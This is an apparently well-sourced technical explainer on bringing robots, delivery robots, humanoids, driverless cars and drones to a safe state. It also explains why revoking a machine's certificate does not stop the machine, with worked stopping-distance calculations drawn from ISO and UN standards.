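# Safe states and the remote suspension or revocation of credentials for robots, driverless vehicles and drones

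## What a safe state and a machine credential are

A machine is in a safe state when the risk it poses is acceptably low and can stay low. A machine credential, usually a certificate paired with a secret key, is digital proof of what a machine is or what it may do. An operator who finds something wrong with a robot, a driverless vehicle or a drone may need both to stop it and to revoke its credential, which withdraws the trust that other machines and services place in it. These two jobs use largely separate equipment, and revoking a credential does not by itself stop the machine.

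A delivery robot may take orders from a cloud service, cross streets to an apartment block, open the entrance and ride the lift to the customer's floor. One in Shanghai passes the gate of a complex that keeps human couriers out, takes the lift and brings the meal to the flat door (the local news outlet 上观新闻, *社区不让外卖骑手进？*, 2026). Uber Eats' robots in Philadelphia travel at up to 5 mph, weigh almost 150 pounds empty and can call a remote human supervisor (PhillyVoice, *Robots to invade Center City sidewalks*, 2026). An analyst estimates that roughly 5,000 delivery robots work in the United States (The Business Times, *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first*).

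### Safe states

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines a safe state as an operating mode, after a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk" (quoted in FAME's *Safe state*, 2025, an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility). *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) drops the link to failure and defines it as any state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, so a machine with no faults must be in a safe state too. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm in ISO 26262 means injury to people and excludes damage to property. The definition assumes a threshold below which people accept the risk but does not specify it.

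A stopped vehicle is therefore not necessarily safe. When a vehicle cannot finish its trip, it stops in what engineers call a minimal risk condition, and standards disagree on whether this is the same as a safe state. Stolte and colleagues distinguish the two because the risk that remains after the stop may still exceed the threshold. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) discusses the same distinction for remotely driven vehicles that lose their connection. A delivery robot that stops halfway across a street, for example, may well be in the worst place on its route. The Business Times lists blocked ambulances among the problems these robots have caused.

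What counts as safe also depends on how the machine is built. According to *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), switching off is enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, while a moving driverless vehicle may have to slow down gradually and send warning signals. An industrial arm on a fixed base can usually lose power without much harm, though the standard stop categories differ in when, or whether, power is cut. A walking robot is liable to collapse without power. Boston Dynamics is testing one, its four-legged Spot, as a parcel carrier between the van and the front door, as Popa describes in *Boston Dynamics is testing Spot as a package delivery robot* (2026). The wheeled cart does much the same job but stays upright when its wheels are locked.

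Stopping safely is a particular problem for humanoids, and *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a matter of probability. The paper's emergency stop starts a fallback controller that steers the robot into a stable stance with both feet on the ground. For each state x of the robot, V(x) is the probability that the controller reaches this stance within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overstretched joint. The robot is safely stoppable only while V(x) is at or above a chosen threshold, so an emergency stop that is safe now may be unsafe half a second later.

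A machine's safe state depends on its surroundings as much as on its build. For a driverless vehicle on a motorway, it is usually a stop on the hard shoulder, but *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the manoeuvre may itself cause a collision if the behaviour of other traffic does not match the planner's assumptions. A multirotor drone falls if its motors stop in the air, so its safe state is usually on the ground, clear of people.

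Some systems, then, are safe when off, and others must keep working to be safe. Stolte and colleagues express this with a function o(f), where f is the combination of faults present:

- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still does its job;
- o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state but has ceased to do its job;
- o(f) = −1 in every other case.

A system with the value 0 is *fail-safe*. One with the value 1 is *fail-operational* if it performs as well as before, and *fail-degraded* if it performs worse, like a car that can still drive but only at reduced speed. The label applies to a particular combination of faults, and it can change with the level of the system being considered. In their example of electronic steering with two motors, a faulty motor that goes limp is fail-safe by itself, but whether the car can still steer depends on the other motor. The delivery robot combines both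 kinds of component. Its drive motors are safe when off, at least on level ground, but its parking brake must keep holding on a ramp, and the radio link that a supervisor uses to find the robot must keep working.

### Keys, certificates and the parties that check them

The robot's credential depends on two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The robot keeps the private key secret, ideally in a protected chip, and anyone may have the public key. The robot uses the private key to compute a signature for each message it signs. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the message, and the test fails if even one character of the message has changed. If the algorithms are sound, nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes.

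A certificate shows whose a public key is, since the key itself carries no name. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the internet standard for the format, defines certificates as data structures that bind public keys to subjects. A certification authority vouches for the binding by signing the certificate. The signed content also includes a serial number and the certificate's validity dates. Since any alteration would invalidate the signature, copies can travel over untrusted networks.

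A relying party is whoever checks a certificate before trusting a message or granting an action. At the apartment block, the relying party is the building. Asia Business Daily's *Baedal Minjok "Robot Delivery to Apartment Front Door... Advancing Autonomous Driving Technology"* describes a Korean robot, Dilly Drive, that connects to the building's home-automation server when it reaches the entrance. Asia Business Daily's *Baemin Accelerates Development of Robot Delivery System Within Apartment Complexes* reports that the company behind that server also runs the link between the shared doors and the control panels in the flats. So even if the robot's maker vouches for it, the building's server controls the door.

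If the robot proves its identity with a certificate, the check works roughly as follows. The server sends a fresh random number, and the robot signs it with its private key. The server then verifies this signature with the public key in the certificate, verifies the authority's signature on the certificate, compares the certificate's dates with its clock, and looks up whether the authority has revoked the serial number. The random number is necessary because certificates are public and can be copied. To sign the number, the robot must hold the private key, which a thief with only a copied certificate doesn't have.

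### Identity, authorisation and the operating permit

The certificate described so far identifies the machine at the door but does not specify what it may do there. Farrell, Housley and Turner (2010), in *An Internet Attribute Certificate Profile for Authorization*, compare an identity certificate to a passport and an authorisation to an entry visa, which a different authority typically issues for a shorter period. They keep the two in separate documents because permissions often change faster than identities, so a combined certificate would have to expire early, and because the body that vouches for an identity usually has no authority to grant permissions. The delivery robot's maker, for example, might issue an identity certificate that lasts for months, while the building grants the robot access to the lobby and the lift for a few hours.

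An operating permit, by contrast, is a legal authorisation and contains no key. In South Korea, certified outdoor robots have pedestrian status as long as they stay within 500 kg and 15 km/h, according to Smart City Korea's *Autonomous Outdoor Delivery Robots* (2023). The Philadelphia robot, at about 68 kg and 8 km/h, would be within both limits. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the newer Coco 2 can reach 13 mph (about 21 km/h) on streets and bike lanes, which would be too fast. Its certificate would still pass every cryptographic check in either country, so a door that checked the certificate would not detect that the robot exceeded the speed limit for pedestrian status.

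### Suspension, revocation and missing answers

Suspension withdraws a credential or permit temporarily, and the issuer can lift it. Revocation is permanent, and the machine needs a new credential or permit afterwards. Cooper and colleagues list typical reasons to revoke a certificate before it expires: the subject's name has changed, its tie to the issuing organisation has ended, or someone has obtained the private key or may have done so. An issuer can also suspend a certificate by placing it on "hold". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, notes that the rules for public websites do not allow holds. A robot operator who wants a temporary withdrawal therefore has to use something other than the website certificate system.

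Sometimes the relying party cannot check the credential's current status, for instance because the lift controller is in a basement without a signal. It fails open if it accepts the credential anyway, and fails closed if it refuses. NHI Management Group, a training provider for machine identity, describes failing open as putting availability ahead of certainty about revocation, which is acceptable in some places and weakens protection in others.

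The refusal can preserve security but still endanger people. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between the two risks. A system that *fails safe* prevents damage to life and property but may still allow a security breach, while one that *fails secure* stays secure but may allow damage. A lift that fails closed keeps out a stolen robot, but it may also strand a legitimate one in a corridor that people need as an escape route.

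### Why revocation does not stop the robot

Suppose the authority revokes the robot's certificate while the robot is rolling along the pavement. Once the other systems have received the revocation, the cloud service stops sending orders, the entrance stays shut and other robots ignore its messages. The robot keeps moving, however, because its motors take their commands from the onboard computer, and nothing on that path checks the certificate unless the designer has built in a check. Revocation can even interfere with stopping the robot, because if the remote supervisor's channel relies on the same certificate, it may close before the stop command gets through.

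The reverse case, a stopped robot whose credential still works, is easier to overlook. The Business Times describes robots that passers-by have kicked over and left on the pavement. Such a robot cannot travel, but its private key still produces valid signatures, and someone who gains control of its computer could use the key to open the apartment block. Pressing the emergency stop does not revoke any of the robot's permissions.

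Kolhe (2026) takes the opposite view in *When Agents Control Physical Systems, IAM Becomes Safety Infrastructure*. Kolhe, who works on security for AI agents at the identity company Okta, argues that access management is "a safety system" for systems that act on the physical world. He proposes a permission for one particular actuator that expires after 5 to 60 minutes. Its expiry can stop the motors if the actuator's own controller is a relying party and acts only while the permission is valid. But a robot moving at 5 mph could travel about 670 metres before even a five-minute permission expired. If the permission expires while the robot is on a crossing, the robot will stay there unless someone has also designed a safe stop.

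### From the trigger to standstill

Whether it is more urgent to put the machine in a safe state or to revoke its credential depends on the reason for acting. A safety trigger is dangerous behaviour by the machine, as when a Serve Robotics robot in Chicago drove through the glass of a bus shelter (CBS News, *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*). Such a robot has to stop, even if its keys are secure. A security trigger is a suspected theft of the private key. Revocation then comes first, since a thief may be using the robot's identity elsewhere while the real robot drives safely. A compliance trigger concerns the legal basis for operating. Chicago's pilot programme runs through May 2027, and if the city did not extend it, even robots with no faults and secure keys would have to leave the pavement. They would not need to stop immediately and could drive themselves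 home.

In each case the operator's reaction passes through a chain of delays.

| Link | Stopping the robot | Withdrawing its credential |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor or a supervisor notices the danger | Someone notices the stolen key or the lapsed permit |
| Decide | The onboard computer or the supervisor chooses to stop | The revocation authority, the body responsible, decides to revoke |
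| Deliver | The command reaches the motor controller | The new status reaches every relying party |
| Enforce | The controller applies the brakes | Each relying party refuses the credential |
| Come to rest | The robot slows down and reaches its safe state | No counterpart: the robot may still be moving |

The total delay is the sum of the links. For a robot that holds its speed v until the brakes engage and then slows at a constant rate a, the distance covered is

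d = v × (t_detect + t_decide + t_deliver + t_enforce) + v² / 2a.

A robot moving at 5 mph (2.2 metres per second) would travel about 36 metres before a remote supervisor could bring it to a stop, assuming that the supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice a problem and 5 to decide, that the command takes 0.5 seconds to arrive and 0.1 to take effect, and that the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Braking accounts for just over 1 metre of that distance. At Coco 2's 13 mph, the same assumptions give 99 metres. Better brakes would hardly shorten either distance, but a sensor on the robot that cut out the supervisor's 15 seconds would eliminate most of both.

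Withdrawing the credential can take far longer. The revocation delay runs from the decision to revoke until no relying party accepts the credential, so it includes delivery and enforcement. Where relying parties depend on a published list of revoked certificates, Cooper and colleagues put the wait at up to an hour, a day or a week, depending on how often the authority issues a new list. Uber recommends its Philadelphia robots for trips under two miles, and two miles at 5 mph take 24 minutes. A robot with a revoked certificate could therefore complete two such trips before the next hourly list, or work its whole shift from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. before the next daily one. Online status checks shorten the wait. Some authorities avoid the list by issuing certificates that expire before anyone could "detect, report, and distribute" a revocation. The IETF, the internet's standards body, wrote *No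 Revocation Available for X.509 Public Key Certificates* for this practice.

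## How a robot is stopped safely

A robot's motor controller can respond to a stop command by cutting the power at once, braking first and then cutting the power, or braking and leaving the power on. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (IEC 60204-1, 2016), the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, calls these stop categories 0, 1 and 2. The right choice depends on the machine, particularly on whether it stays upright without power.

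### The three stop categories

The categories differ in what happens to the motors' power:

- Category 0: the controller removes the power immediately, and friction or mechanical brakes bring the machine to rest. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes this as an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1: the motors stay powered while they slow the machine down, and the controller removes the power once it has stopped.
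- Category 2: the motors slow the machine down in the same way, but the power stays on afterwards so that they can hold its position.

Modern motor drives usually perform a category 0 stop with a function called safe torque off. The drive stays connected to its supply but stops feeding the motor the current it needs to produce torque. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, this saves the cost of separate power switches and shortens the response time. The same page says that safe torque off is meant to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor, because a motor without torque coasts.

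If a delivery robot loses motor torque at 5 mph and only rolling resistance slows it, at about 0.2 metres per second squared, it would roll for about 12 metres, compared with just over 1 metre under braking. On a downhill slope steeper than about 1 in 50, it would not stop at all. A robot arm that loses torque while holding a load in the air has a similar problem, because gravity immediately pulls the load down.

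Robot arms therefore usually have brakes that springs press shut and an electric current holds open, so a power cut applies them automatically. On one family of arms from the robot maker ABB, a category 0 stop closes the brakes and also makes the motors work as generators, which slows the arm further. ABB says this gives the shortest possible stopping time and distance, so an "uncontrolled" stop can be quicker than a controlled one. However, such hard braking strains the gears and may shake a load loose.

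SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions* describes a timed version of the category 1 stop, called safe stop 1, in which a safety relay cuts power to the motor after a set delay. If the braking fails, the motor may keep driving until the relay opens and only then coast. A designer calculating the worst-case stopping distance therefore has to include travel at full speed for the whole delay.

Category 0 suits a machine that stops quickly by itself, or a case where the fault may lie in the electronics that would control the braking. Category 1 is better for a machine with a lot of momentum, or one that must set down its load before it loses power. Category 2 suits short interruptions, such as when someone walks past an arm that should then resume work. But the motors stay powered and can move again if the controller fails, so a separate safety function has to monitor the standstill. ABB's *Safety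 manual for robot* lets the installer choose category 0 or 1 for the emergency-stop and protective-stop inputs, but not category 2.

### How much distance a stop needs

A stop protects people only if it finishes before they reach the moving parts. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), also known as ISO 13855, calls the distance this requires the separation distance. It runs from the point where a sensor or other safeguard responds to the edge of the danger zone. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current formula, which dates from the edition of November 2024:

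S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is the approach speed, 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. T is the total time from the sensor's response until the danger has passed, including the control system's reaction and the braking. D_DS is how far a part of the body can get past the safeguard before the safeguard responds. Z covers other uncertainties, such as measurement errors and brakes that weaken with use.

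If T is 0.5 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres before the machine stops. If an arm can also reach 0.85 metres past the edge of the sensor's field undetected, and Z is 0.1 metres, the sensor has to respond when the person is 1.75 metres away. Every extra tenth of a second in T adds 16 centimetres to that distance.

T should therefore be the worst-case value. Pilz says that anyone measuring T must use the highest of ten readings. The manual for one robot arm, *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance*, gives category 0 figures for the arm at full reach and full speed, carrying its maximum load of 6 kg.

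A mobile robot also moves towards the person while it is stopping. For that case, where the person's direction is unknown, the 2024 edition adds a term S_M to the formula:

S_M = v₀ × T − (d / 2) × t_m² + (a / 2) × t_c²

Here v₀ is the robot's speed at the start, d its deceleration and t_m the time it spends braking. The last term allows for a robot that is still accelerating at a rate a during the control system's response time t_c. For example, a warehouse robot travels at a steady 1 metre per second, responds in 0.2 seconds and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 0.7 seconds to stop and covers 0.45 metres. The person covers 1.12 metres in the same time, so the two must be at least 1.57 metres apart before any allowance is added.

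The formula in the ISO standard applies only to people aged 14 and over and doesn't cover running, jumping or falling. A pavement robot regularly meets children and runners, so its designer has to assume higher approach speeds than those in the standard. The standard also excludes "gravity falls", which include a robot toppling onto someone.

### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO published a thorough revision in February 2025. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot itself and distinguishes three stopping functions. A person triggers the emergency stop, a protective device such as a laser scanner triggers the protective stop, and the normal stop is for everyday use, such as at the end of a shift.

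The normal stop also has a safety purpose. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains that this stop should halt the robot without making it drop its load and keep workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

The standard grades each safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously, meaning that it would not work when needed. The grades, called performance levels, run from a (lowest) to e. IBF Solutions gives a default of level c for the emergency stop and level d for the protective stop. Level c allows up to 3 dangerous failures per million hours, and level d fewer than 1. The emergency stop probably has the lower grade because it is an extra measure for when something else has gone wrong, while people rely on the protective stop every time they walk up to the robot. Designers can deviate from the defaults if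 they do a more extensive risk assessment.

Another mandatory function limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second when someone has to work close to it. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, lists such a speed limit among the functions that protect operators while the usual safeguards are off. If a robot moving at 250 millimetres per second takes half a second to stop, it travels at most 12.5 centimetres in that time.

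The 2011 edition generally required level d and a redundant design, so that no single fault could disable the function. The new edition drops the general requirement for redundancy. An engineer from the chipmaker Analog Devices who worked on the revision writes in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that, after years of debate, the committee agreed on a limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. A single channel can meet this limit if it runs for an average of 62 years before a dangerous failure and its self-tests detect 90% of such failures. He argues that modern chips are far more reliable than the mechanical parts they replace, though his employer sells such chips. He also points out that design mistakes are a greater concern in complex technology than random hardware faults, and that a second copy of the same design would contain the same mistakes.

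The limit allows each robot about one dangerous failure every 260 years of continuous operation, or almost four a year across a fleet of 1,000 robots that never switch off. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, provided a test found the fault before anyone needed the stop.

Delivery robots don't have to meet any of this. CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition of the first part, excludes service robots that the public can approach. It also excludes the mobility hazards of an arm mounted on a mobile platform. The EU's Official Journal listed the standard under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. According to IBF Solutions, a manufacturer that follows it can now presume that its industrial robots meet the directive's requirements on the points the standard covers.

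### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Even a reliable brake is no help if the software applies it too late. The software that plans a modern robot's movements may include neural networks, and nobody can check its behaviour in every situation. Engineers often deal with this by using a design called Simplex, in which a complex controller drives the robot in normal operation and a much simpler backup controller only brings it to a safe state. A monitor checks the robot many times a second and switches control to the backup when necessary. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the backup, because these can override the complex controller whatever it does.

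The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still bring the robot to a safe state. Let R be the set of all states from which it can do so. The robot keeps moving until the next check and during the switch itself, so the monitor may leave the complex controller in charge only if the robot's current state and every state it could reach in that time are in R.

For a wheeled robot heading towards an obstacle at distance x, the condition is

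x > v × τ + a × τ² / 2 + (v + a × τ)² / 2b

where v is the robot's speed, τ the time until the backup could start to brake if the monitor waited for its next check, a the strongest acceleration the complex controller could command, and b the braking deceleration. At 2.2 metres per second, with τ = 0.1 seconds, a = 1 and b = 2 metres per second squared, the monitor has to switch at 1.55 metres. The braking distance alone is 1.21 metres. If the monitor waited until then, the robot could still hit the obstacle at about 1.2 metres per second, over half its original speed.

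Switching too early also causes problems. A monitor set to 3 metres would stop the delivery robot for every pedestrian within that distance ahead, so the robot would make little progress on a busy pavement. For a humanoid, each stop is also a risk, because Sun and colleagues' V(x), the probability that the fallback controller reaches a stable stance, is never quite 1. If it is 0.99 and the monitor triggers 20 needless stops a day, the humanoid will fail to reach a stable stance about once every five days.

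Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety systems, thinks most current designs switch too early. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, he argues that their safety layers interpret too little of the situation and so assume a worst case that rarely occurs. He proposes an intermediate layer that would slow, reroute or pause the robot before a full stop became necessary. This would probably reduce needless stops. But a layer that interprets its surroundings is complex and hard to verify, so the simple monitor would have to remain underneath it.

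The monitor also needs reliable information. If it gets the robot's position from the same camera as the complex controller, a dirty lens can give both of them the wrong position.

### Robots that fall without power

Bivans also warns that a category 0 stop can increase the danger from a walking humanoid, because without power it can't catch itself or lower itself under control. As a rough estimate, if a robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid, uniform pole, its head hits the ground at √(3gL), or about 7 metres per second, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the robot's height. The falling robot can strike anyone within 1.7 metres. With locked joints, a lean of 1 degree grows to 30 degrees in about 1.4 seconds. If the knees go limp, the robot collapses sooner.

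A planned stop has more stages for a humanoid robot than for a robot arm. The humanoid finishes its current step, puts both feet on the ground, lowers itself until it kneels or sits, and only then cuts the power. In effect, this is a category 1 stop in which the robot counts as stopped once it rests in a posture that needs no power. Standing still is only a temporary solution, because the robot needs its motors to balance and will fall when the battery runs out.

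In an emergency, a legged robot may not have time to sit down before it is stopped. The red button on the back of the RBQ, a four-legged robot, puts all joints into "High Damping", according to *Emergency Stop Procedures* in Rainbow Robotics' manual. The joints then resist movement but no longer accept commands, and the robot may sink to the floor. A damped joint typically resists movement with a torque proportional to its speed, so it can slow a fall but cannot hold up a weight. For example, if gravity exerts 30 newton metres on a joint with a damping of 60 newton metre seconds per radian, the joint bends at a steady 0.5 radians (29 degrees) per second, whereas an undamped joint would keep accelerating.

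The emergency button in the RBQ's app instead cuts power to all motors. The legs don't lock afterwards, so the robot can still slide or roll on stairs or a slippery slope. The manual tells people to check the floor and the robot's posture before approaching. It also advises against using the button on the robot for everyday stops, because the robot stops controlling its balance each time.

Rainbow Robotics tells users to allow up to about 1 metre for the RBQ to stop on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors. If the robot takes a second to stop over that metre, a person walking towards it covers another 1.6 metres, so the two must start at least 2.6 metres apart, before adding any safety margin.

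Damping is not always better than cutting the power. If the robot has trapped someone's hand, a damped leg can only be lifted slowly. An unpowered leg moves more easily, but the robot's body may fall. A bystander who presses the stop button can hardly be expected to weigh these risks, so the designer has to decide in advance what the button does. Wireless stop buttons involve the same choice and add the problem of a lost signal.

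Researchers have also developed ways for a robot to respond when it is about to fall. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of 121 studies, describes an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues that predicts a loss of balance more than a second ahead. That could be long enough to take a corrective step or start to crouch. For cases where the robot can't avoid falling, Cai and colleagues built a library of "self-protective" falls. The robot picks one that suits its current state and lands in the safest posture available.

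These methods help bystanders less than they may appear to. Moving into a posture that protects the robot's head and joints might swing an arm towards someone nearby. Like other monitors, a fall predictor gives earlier warnings when it is set to be more sensitive, but it also makes the robot crouch unnecessarily more often. The review also describes work by Ding and colleagues, who train the robot to stop quickly without falling as it learns its movements. This addresses the problem earlier, because such a robot would spend less time in states from which it can't stop safely.

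### The draft standard for balancing robots

No published ISO standard yet specifies how an industrial robot that balances should stop. According to BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, the proposal for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility, and the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, does not apply to industrial sites.

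The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, so committee members were still commenting on the text and the requirements could change. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. Novanta says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. If so, the standard may not specify whether a humanoid should kneel, sit or damp its joints.

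The draft summarized in ISO's *Robotics* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, and it applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It would therefore not cover a humanoid that delivers parcels to front doors.

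## How a driverless vehicle or a drone ends a trip safely

A driverless car that can't finish its trip has to keep driving until it reaches a place to stop. Engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it ends when the car has stopped in a minimal risk condition. A drone that loses its radio link has a similar task, but it can stay in the air only as long as its battery lasts.

### From the trigger to a sustained standstill

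The international standard ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), covers cars and other light vehicles at automation levels 3 to 5. At level 3, the system drives but may ask a human to take over. At level 4, it has to handle failures by itself, but only within the conditions its developer designed it for, such as a mapped city in dry weather. A level 5 system has no such limits.

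The standard gives three examples of what can trigger the manoeuvre. A part of the car or of its driving system fails, the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, or, at level 3, the human doesn't respond to the request to take over. An example state diagram then shows the sequence, which can differ between systems:

1. Normal operation: the system drives the car.
2. Minimal risk manoeuvre: the system still drives, but only in order to stop.
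3. Minimal risk condition: the car has come to rest.
4. Sustained standstill: the system keeps the car at rest, for example on a slope.
5. Manual driving: a person has taken over.

Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system can't return to normal operation by itself. A false alarm that starts the manoeuvre therefore leads to a full stop, even if the fault clears a second later. A car that waits for a heavy shower to pass and then drives on has made only a temporary stop, provided the rain was within its design conditions.

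The manoeuvre should stop the car in the safest achievable way, which is rarely the quickest. Collision avoidance keeps running during the manoeuvre, so the car can still brake hard for an obstacle. If a failure disables the driving system, a separate vehicle function has to bring the car to a controlled stop in its path, much like the simple backup controller in a robot.

ISO 23793-1 doesn't cover how a system detects a failure or decides to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. Two cars with the same fault could therefore follow the standard and still begin to stop at different times.

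### Straight, in the lane or on the shoulder

The standard distinguishes three types of stop, and each needs more working equipment than the one before:

- In a straight stop (type 1), the car brakes without steering along the lane. It needs working brakes and enough stability not to swerve.
- In an in-lane stop (type 2), the car also follows its lane. It needs steering and some way to locate the lane, either from the markings or, where there are none, from a digital map or crash barriers.
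- In a road shoulder stop (type 3), the car leaves the traffic. It usually also needs sensors that cover the lanes beside and behind it, and enough drive power to reach the shoulder.

Part 1 of the standard sets requirements and tests for only the first two types. ISO registered part 2, which covers the shoulder stop, as a new project in August 2024 and was still developing it in November 2025.

Stopping in a straight line is suitable only at low speeds or on straight roads. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, which is gentle even for a motorway, a car that travels straight for a distance of s metres drifts about s² / 2,000 metres sideways. If it has 0.9 metres of free lane on each side, it crosses the marking after 42 metres. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it could stop within that distance only from 66 km/h or less. From 108 km/h, it would stop more than 6 metres to the side,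 well into the next lane or beyond the edge of the road.

The system chooses a type of stop based on the state of the car and the surrounding traffic, and it may switch types during the manoeuvre. The standard gives principles for this choice but no algorithm. A simple method would be to start with the shoulder stop, check that everything it needs still works and that there is a gap in the traffic, and move to a less demanding type if either check fails.

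The best choice also depends on speed. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances) might stop immediately. At 15 km/h the shuttle needs only about 2 metres to stop, so it covers almost no road that its sensors haven't already scanned.

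### The limits in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets time and braking limits for one kind of level 3 system, which drives on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. When the system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over. Within 4 seconds, it must make the warning more insistent, with a vibration or similar signal if the car is moving. If the driver still hasn't responded, the system must wait until at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the minimal risk manoeuvre. The car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once and brake harder.

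Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, calculates that the whole process, from asking the driver to take over until the car stops, takes about 14 seconds from 60 km/h and 19 seconds from 130 km/h. In those 19 seconds the car covers about 520 metres, 360 of them before it starts to brake. If the system knows about an event in advance, such as the exit where the motorway section ends, it has to ask the driver early enough that the car can still stop before that point.

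The regulation requires the car to stop wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances. A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to get to the hard shoulder. It normally has to wait 3 seconds before the first lane change, and it must not force a vehicle approaching from behind to brake sharply. The free distance it needs behind it is

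D = Δv × B + Δv² / 2A + v × C

where v is the car's own speed and Δv is how much faster the other vehicle is travelling. A is the deceleration the car may impose on that vehicle, 3.7 metres per second squared. B is the time before the other driver starts to brake, 0.4 seconds if the car has been clearly visible beforehand, and C is the remaining gap, 0.5 seconds for a move towards a slower lane.

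If the rear sensors detect no vehicle, the system still has to assume that one is at the limit of their range and approaching at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. On a road with a limit of 130 km/h, a car needs 58 metres of free lane behind it when travelling at 100 km/h, but 145 metres once it has slowed to 50 km/h. A car that brakes too early can therefore become unable to reach the shoulder, although the regulation relaxes the assumed speed for the final move onto the shoulder.

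After the car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car may not move again without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine.

The driver can also take over during the manoeuvre, which creates another risk. In Karakaya's studies, drivers often preferred a different manoeuvre from the one the car performed, which was the main reason they intervened. Someone who grabs the wheel to overtake an obstacle while the car is steering for the shoulder may not have checked the next lane. Showing drivers the traffic in neighbouring lanes reduced the risk of collision under some conditions.

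### Braking without forward sensors

From 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared travels

30² / (2 × 4) = 112.5 metres

before it stops, which takes 7.5 seconds. A car that has just lost its forward sensors has to drive this stretch without seeing it. If the sensors had a range of 150 metres when they failed, the car has already checked the whole stretch for stationary obstacles. But it can't detect anything that moves into its path afterwards, and 7.5 seconds is long enough for a pedestrian to cross three lanes.

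The vehicle ahead is a more common danger. Suppose it is 48 metres away and travelling at the same speed when the sensors fail, and its driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared at that moment. It stops after 56 metres, which leaves the car behind 104 metres to stop in. That car needs 112.5 metres, so it hits the vehicle ahead at about 29 km/h.

Braking harder would prevent this collision but could cause another from behind. At 8 metres per second squared, the car would stop after 56 metres, so a human driver following 45 metres behind would have 101 metres in which to stop. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, they need 120 metres. The gentler stop would give them 157 metres.

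A car that drives at motorway speed therefore needs a second way of detecting obstacles ahead that keeps working if the first fails, such as a radar with its own power supply. The backup has to cover the road to the stopping point well enough to trigger harder braking when something is in the way, but it doesn't have to be good enough for normal driving.

### UN Regulation 185

Regulation 157 covers only systems that can hand over to a driver. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. This regulation, UN Regulation 185, applies to cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

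The new regulation relies less on fixed tests with pass marks. A summary of the UN sessions in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) describes its three main elements: the manufacturer's safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

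Regulation 185 calls the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". It specifies when the vehicle must reach this condition but not how or where, according to a proposal for the official guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the proposal, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. The proposal lists four possible places to stop: the vehicle's own lane, the shoulder, somewhere beyond the next motorway exit and the nearest parking space.

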